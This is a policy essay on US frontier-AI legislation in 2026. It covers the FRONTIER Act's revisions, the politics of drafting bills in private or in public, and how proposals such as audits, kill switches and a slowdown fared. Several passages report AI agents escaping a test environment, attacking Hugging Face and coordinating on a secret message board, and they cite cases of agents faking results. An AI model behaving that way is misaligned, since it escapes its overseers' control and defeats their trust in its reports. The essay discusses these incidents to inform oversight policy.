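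The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of further revisions, with the bill text to follow. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revisions, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those specifically regulating AI development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Only those weaker than the federal law |
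| Expiry | After three years | None listed in the official summary | No change reported |
| Outside reviews | Of compliance and of whether safeguards are adequate | Compliance for large developers, adequacy only for very large ones | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
| Incidents to report | Stolen or altered models, failed safeguards, loss of control | Stolen models, actual harm, loss of control, dangerous deception of the developer | More incidents |
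| Emergency halt | No section on it | Commerce Department may suspend a model | No change reported |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No change reported |
| Sponsors | Three from each party | The same six | Trahan, without Obernolte so far |

### What exposure changed

The clearest effect was on state laws. The July bill no longer affected rules on training data or watermarks, and it expressly preserved laws that protect minors. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, credits seven weeks of feedback for this and for stronger auditing and reporting. It collects praise chosen by the sponsor, but several of the people quoted had criticised the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, said the new version should give people confidence that Congress was worth engaging. Anton Leicht, who had thought the early campaigns premature,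 called the bill "actually worth going for".

Some changes weakened the bill. The June draft's highest tier began at $500 million in annual revenue. The July version required a continuing review of whether safeguards were adequate only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. An aide to Trahan told Transformer in June that the introduced bill would make companies do whatever their reviewer considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, contains no such duty. A reviewer who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the summary mentions no power to order a smaller fix before then. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed private reviewers, praised the bill and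 asked for this gap to be filled.

The July bill also omitted the whistleblower section. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving employees no way to report a violation. The sponsors may have left the section out because they had split the package so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Public criticism is an unlikely cause, since few of the draft's critics wanted less protection for whistleblowers. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte said in September that eleven of the other pieces had cleared the House Science Committee. None had reached the House floor.

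The emergency powers are the hardest change to explain. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and either could be renewed only on fresh findings. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day. Some commenters had probably asked for something like this. But the bill also appeared in the week when OpenAI's agents were in the news for escaping a test, and one of the Republican sponsors, Erin Houchin, cited the escape in the announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If the sponsors had kept their draft private, they might still have added the same powers that week.

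Comments are an even less likely explanation for the November revisions. ARI and others had asked since June for states to keep the right to pass stronger laws, but Trahan adopted that position only after the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and needed Obernolte's agreement less. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026, which Mondaq describes, had proposed to override state laws only where they conflicted with the federal one, so the idea was available all along.

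Because of that change, the bill also lost its bipartisan support, at least for the time being. On the same day as Trahan's revisions, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy announced a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The two proposals were now competing for the same supporters, one as an outline and the other as a summary of changes to an older text. By late November critics were again comparing promises, whereas in June they had something specific to correct.

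Even so, publishing the draft was probably a good decision. A formal bill would have met the same objections to overriding state laws, and its sponsors would have looked weaker if they had rewritten it after seven weeks. All six sponsors also kept their names on the draft through the summer. But the draft could not reopen its central bargain, in which Obernolte wanted to override state laws and Trahan wanted national safety rules. Until November, public criticism could only narrow that trade.

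### Quiet influence and democratic legitimacy

The political scientist David Stasavage argued in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004) that representatives who bargain in public have a reason to take uncompromising positions to show their loyalty, even when they privately know that a compromise would be better for the people they represent. They are freer to change their minds when the talks are closed. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution met behind closed doors in 1787, and James Madison later said that public debates would have made agreement impossible.

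The delegates then published the whole text, and state conventions argued about it for months. Critics could not rewrite the document, but their complaints led to the Bill of Rights. Private drafting of AI proposals is likewise easiest to defend when everyone affected has time to read the result and change it before it binds them. A regulation that officials announce in final form fails this test, and so does a voluntary testing scheme whose rules are classified.

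Publication can still come too late for the public to have much influence, because some options are gone by then. Susan Webb Yackee found in a 2012 study of US agencies that informal lobbying before a rule's publication can affect what the rule contains and whether the agency proposes it at all. Anyone who objected in June 2026 to the whole idea of overriding state AI laws was opposing a deal that two legislators had spent months making.

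Advocates who prefer quiet preparation sometimes say it serves the public interest, because a badly timed debate could ruin a law that would save lives. They may be right about a particular law, but companies that want weaker rules can make the same argument, and officials cannot check either claim if nobody else knows about the meeting. Disclosing who attended and who paid inhibits frank discussion much less than publishing a transcript would. The 2023 articles about Horizon and RAND were mainly about money, which the organisations could have disclosed without revealing their advice.

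Secrecy is also hard to keep. If 30 people have a draft and each independently has a 3% chance of passing it to a reporter, there is a 60% chance that at least one will. With 100 readers, the chance is 95%. The unilateralist's curse rests on the same arithmetic. Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) report in *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* that more than a dozen people described the Great American AI Act to Politico before its release.

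Important drafts are also more likely to leak, because more people have a reason to stop them. An official who is losing an argument inside the White House can reopen it by leaking the draft to the press. A congressional office that dislikes a company's bill can let a reporter publish it and leave the criticism to others. Advocates cannot choose when this happens, so they need a version of their draft that they could defend the next morning, a list of who has seen it, and a plain account of who paid for it.

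## Which AI proposals were taken up after the incidents of 2026

Advocates also had no control over the date of the year's most important AI incident. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the secret message board the agents used to work together.

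According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs before the July attack that its models were breaking out of tests. Officials were already nervous about AI hacking because of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the attack gave them an actual break-in to discuss. It was serious enough to alarm people but was not a catastrophe.

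### Signs of an open window

Congress reacted quickly at first. On 23 July House members introduced two bills on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. On 10 September *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce another within a week or so. Six days later *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said the chance to act before the midterm elections had almost gone, although a few senators were still trying. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) said Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

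House members from both parties returned to the subject after the elections, launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November that had more than two dozen members by 1 December. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to investigate AI malfunctions quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. If Signé's distinction applies, the agenda window opened in July, but the decision window had not opened by December.

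Voters changed their minds less than politicians did. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos in October that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same share as in August 2025. The share of Americans who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough to be sampling error. Most people were already worried before the attack, so the attack does not explain their worry well, but it may explain why Congress started paying attention.

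### Five proposals before and after the attack

The attack allows a rough natural test of early promotion, because proposals with very different histories were exposed to the same event. The starting dates below are partly a matter of judgement, since almost any idea has earlier versions, as the history of Medicare showed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, recommended work on outside audits and more sharing of information about AI incidents. The later dates come from Sam Altman's Senate testimony, the open letter on a pause and Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down.

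| Proposal | First prominent statement | Years in circulation | Early reception | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | 2020 report | 6½ | Specialists interested; California vetoed one mandate and dropped another | Law in Illinois, starting in 2028; in federal bills |
| Incident reporting | 2020 report | 6½ | Relatively little resistance | Law in California, New York and the EU; in federal bills |
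| Government power to halt a model | Altman's testimony, May 2023 | 3½ | Suspicion of regulatory capture; milder versions failed in two states | In federal bills, none passed |
| Outside evaluators inside laboratories | Amodei's essay, September 2026 | ¼ | Quick support from a rival | Voluntary promises from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Slowdown or pause | Open letter, March 2023 | 3¾ | Ridicule and industry opposition | Some company leaders in favour; federal bill not passed |

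Audits and incident reporting, the two oldest ideas, had the most success, but the attack was not the cause. Illinois enacted its audit law on 6 July, five days before the attack began, and California and New York had adopted incident reporting in 2025. The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act also contained both ideas. Years of discussion among specialists may have helped them, or they may have lasted because they threatened companies less than the other proposals did.

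Audits were also popular well before the attack. In a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in summer 2025, 78% of respondents, including 82% of Republicans, supported government audits of AI software already in use, with companies required to fix any problems. RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) notes that majorities also worried about stifling innovation. After the 2026 elections, Senator John Hickenlooper listed strong third-party evaluation requirements among his priorities for the new Congress. The six companies that signed September's voluntary White House accord agreed to work with "independent auditors", but CNA found no stated consequences for a company that does not.

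The attack mostly changed what people wanted in incident reports. A rule that applies only after serious harm would have missed the earlier escapes at OpenAI, which were the most useful warnings. METR responded by asking companies to track such events systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require prompt reports of failed safeguards and lost control over agents, according to Crowell & Moring. Those criteria fit what happened in July better than deaths or property damage would.

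If the attack revived any proposal, it was most likely the power to halt a model. In May 2023 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that could license the most capable AI systems and revoke those licences. Critics suspected that he wanted to keep out competitors. A milder version failed with SB 1047. The June 2026 federal draft did not include a power to halt models, but the July bill did.

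The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they or their staff had probably written much of it beforehand.

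Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Having a draft ready helped the sponsors respond in two days, but they still needed time to check it against the facts of the attack. As of late November the bill was in committee, where they could still change what it covers.

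The proposal to have outside evaluators work inside laboratories was taken up quickly, making it the exception to any rule about long incubation. Outsiders had tested some models before release since at least 2023, but on 12 September Amodei proposed embedding them in the companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Polsby would probably have called this an acute innovation, since the people who proposed it ran the organisations that had to carry it out, which let them act faster than a campaign group could have.

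A company that voluntarily admits evaluators also decides what they see. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the July attack but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, though some of the warning signs came weeks earlier. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. A law could guarantee that access and prevent companies from narrowing it when the findings become embarrassing.

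### From "pause" to "pace"

Of the five proposals, the pause had the worst start. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called in an open letter for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the laboratories to use that time to agree on safety protocols, which independent experts would audit, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

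The letter's first list of signatures contained forgeries, including one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the proposal a terrible idea. Several AI ethics researchers whose work the letter cited accused it of spreading fear about imaginary dangers and ignoring what companies were already doing to people. People laughed at a White House briefing that week when a reporter quoted the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the letter too weak, as predicting that everyone on Earth would die.

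None of the leading laboratories stopped for the six months, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, slowing down was "practically taboo" in the technology industry when the letter appeared. Altman argued that people in democracies should cheer for OpenAI because otherwise authoritarian governments would succeed. Microsoft's Brad Smith also gave competition with China as a reason to continue.

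The idea had more public support than the ridicule in the press that spring suggested. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) also reported that 86% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Jack Clark of Anthropic interpreted the poll as showing a gap between elite and popular opinion.

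Campaigners kept making the demand and made it stricter. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump.

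In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would halt data centre construction until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and prevent it from raising utility bills. It would also use export controls to discourage companies from building abroad. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* argues that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective" and does not address how to reach an international treaty. The article, by an editor who takes extreme risks seriously, gives the bill "virtually zero chance" of becoming law.

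The same article suggests that the bill's supporters want different things. Sanders spoke at length about human extinction, but Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Environmental and labour groups have more members than AI safety groups and could drop the safety clauses in a negotiation. One reader replied that safety advocates should first earn trust by helping with the populists' causes. Both could be right, since AI safety groups could earn that trust and still be outvoted.

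In the second half of the year, people began to talk about "pacing" the frontier. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter, appeared in July, and Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies coordinate how fast they advance and that governments cooperate internationally. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman, who in 2023 had told people to cheer for OpenAI, also agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", ANI reported.

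These men had commercial reasons to prefer coordination to stopping alone. In February, Anthropic had already given up its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and an agreement that bound everyone would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down. It could also protect the leading companies. Their support is still a real change from 2023, but a politician has good reason to ask what each company would postpone.

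Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to ban, until safeguards are in place, models that can improve themselves with little human help. A request to go somewhat slower looks moderate next to these bills, consistent with Simonovits's surveys.

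### Who still rejects a slowdown

President Trump remains the most important opponent. He argues that slowing down would help China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, notes that he will still hold the veto and has repeatedly said AI needs little regulation. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives would have to vote against him.

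Republicans are divided over the pace of AI development. In a poll that the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published in October, about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, the Los Angeles Times reports (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

A complete stop has much less public support than a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% of Americans thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Many people apparently want AI to slow down and their country to stay ahead. A bill to slow AI would force them to choose unless China agreed to slow down too.

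Leicht rejects an indefinite pause but could accept a coordinated slowdown. He told ChinaTalk in August that no government would knowingly crash the stock market by stopping investment in AI. He also doubted that people who dislike AI for different reasons could agree on what to pause. Someone worried about jobs might be satisfied if companies stopped selling AI agents, even if those companies kept building stronger models for internal use, which is where the July attack began.

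His third objection is that a pause could let China improve its own chip industry. The United States leads in AI partly because it has better access to advanced chips, so it could lose its advantage permanently. A fair treaty would then have to cover chip manufacturing too, and inspectors would struggle to verify Chinese industrial policy. Leicht acknowledges that people who expect extinction would accept the economic losses, but they would still have to find a government willing to impose them.

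### Did the 2023 letter help?

The main argument that the letter helped is that it made its demand familiar. By 2026 politicians had heard the demand for three years, campaign groups existed to repeat it, and Amodei did not have to explain why anyone would want to slow down. Musk's support also lasted from the first letter to the September essay, even though he founded an AI company in between. But the executives had their own evidence, including incidents inside their companies, and might have reached the same view without the letter.

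The argument that promoting a pause early did harm rests on the fact that people who now want slower progress often avoid the word "pause". Perhaps they avoid it because of its reputation, but a simpler explanation is that they mean something different, since a company that paces itself keeps training models. If only the word was damaged, its supporters lost little by replacing it. The history does suggest that a discredited proposal has some chance of being adopted later, so r in the simple model is above zero, although nobody has yet passed a pause into law.

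Events probably affected the timing more than the letter did. Altman took his 2023 position before his own company's agents carried out an attack and his 2026 position after it, while public support for slowing down was high throughout. Events also influenced which policies came first. Leicht complained that the voluntary testing system set up by Trump's June order concentrated on hacking because Mythos happened to be good at it. Early access lets defenders repair software before a model's release, but nobody can prepare vaccines for every pathogen that a future model might help design.

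Five proposals in one country are not enough to separate these influences. Audits differ from a pause in cost, age and sponsors, so even a perfect match between years in circulation and success would have several possible explanations. The EU already required some incident reports before any of this happened. The table also omits proposals that advocates kept secret. It would have omitted Anthropic's draft federal bill if nobody had leaked it in October, and other groups may have drafts that they decided not to use after July. The comparison therefore cannot show whether quiet preparation did better.

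### How ready the advocates were

On 25 July, less than two weeks after the attack, Leong asked other members of an effective altruism forum how to use the moment (*What should the EA community be doing now*, 2026). Leong thought the attack had opened the Overton window wide, but warned that it might close again, as it had after ChatGPT's release. Few people replied, and nobody offered a plan. One person wrote that this was the first AI development their mother had heard of. Another had read comments on Reddit from people who hated data centres but dismissed the attack as AI marketing.

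This thread was short, so it is weak evidence of what organisations had prepared. It resembles the discussion after ChatGPT's release, when people in the field also asked why they had so little to offer. The Reddit comments count against Elmore's hope that a prepared public will recognise a warning shot. These readers had heard warnings for years, and some had learned to treat every alarming story about AI as advertising.

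Other advocates had more to offer by then. The FRONTIER Act had grown out of months of negotiation, *Frontier AI Auditing* had been public since January, and METR already had a collection of incidents to compare with the attack. The government was less ready. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the administration overreacted to Mythos because it had built no capacity or expertise beforehand and so had no milder way to respond. He argued that officials who ignore a problem for long enough are more likely to do something drastic when they notice it.

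Leicht had advised advocates to prepare for a different date. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, written early in the year, he predicted deadlock until the midterms, then a short window in the new Congress before presidential candidates began campaigning in late 2027 (Leicht, 2026). He did not foresee the July attack, and as late as August he doubted that catastrophic risk would become a major political issue. But Congress adjourned without passing a broad AI law, so his timeline still held in December.

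He also advised advocates to prepare by looking for "the best versions of bad ideas", since legislators would arrive with their own priorities, such as jobs or child safety. A child-safety bill could require testing AI models for deception and flattery, which would also help against larger risks. Negotiators might remove a separate section on catastrophic risk as soon as it got in the way. The July attack weakens this advice somewhat, because it gave legislators a reason to discuss loss of control directly. Even the Republican senator Ted Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk.

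Leicht thought Trump would probably sign a bill with broad support, since a veto would embarrass Vice President Vance, a likely presidential candidate. Nobody had tested this by December. Senate Democrats were still arguing about whether to create a special committee on AI, which could take up some of the months Leicht wanted them to use.

On Green-Lowe's schedule, a well-supported bill takes 29 months to produce working regulations, so one introduced in January 2027 would do so in June 2029, five months after the next president takes office.
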